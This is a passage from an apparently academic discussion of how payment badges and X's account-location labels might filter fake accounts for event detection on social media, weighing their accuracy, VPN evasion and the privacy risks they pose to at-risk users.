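Payment is a simpler barrier. In late 2022, Twitter began selling its blue check mark for about $8 a month, so badges for 13 accounts cost about $104 a month. A badge costs an attacker much more than a phone verification, but it only shows that someone paid, as the Pentagon hoax demonstrated. Van Roy and Yan, who studied how sellers manipulate recommendations, noted that asking users for a credit card would reduce fake identities but also intrude on privacy and drive people away. For event detection, that would mean fewer witnesses.

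Since November 2025, X has shown the country where an account is based, which has helped expose some accounts that posed as locals. Fortune (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a firm that tracks misinformation, had found popular "American" political accounts based in Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. The disinformation researcher Darren Linvill found that an account posing as a British supporter of Scottish independence had connected through an Iranian app store, which supported his earlier suspicion that Iran ran it (Huo, 2025).

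X's head of product said that the location labels would be 99.99% accurate after an update, but nobody outside the company could check this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *X's New Feature Raises Questions About Foreign Origins of U.S. Political Accounts*. X had already removed the country where each account was created, because the data were unreliable for old accounts (Axios, 2025). A second Fortune article (2025) reports that the label placed the American YouTuber Hank Green in Japan. A virtual private network, which routes a connection through another country, can also change the label, although X warns users when it suspects one.

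A label could at best confirm the harbour town's continent and country, which are two of the four matches in Rahimizadeh and Shayegan's location score. It would make a foreign operator's work slightly harder but would not hinder an operator in the same country.

Human Rights Watch warns in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) that the location labels expose users to privacy violations and to repression by governments abroad. In countries that punish speech, X lets users show only their region. A detector that required a country would then discount the witnesses with the most reason to hide theirs.
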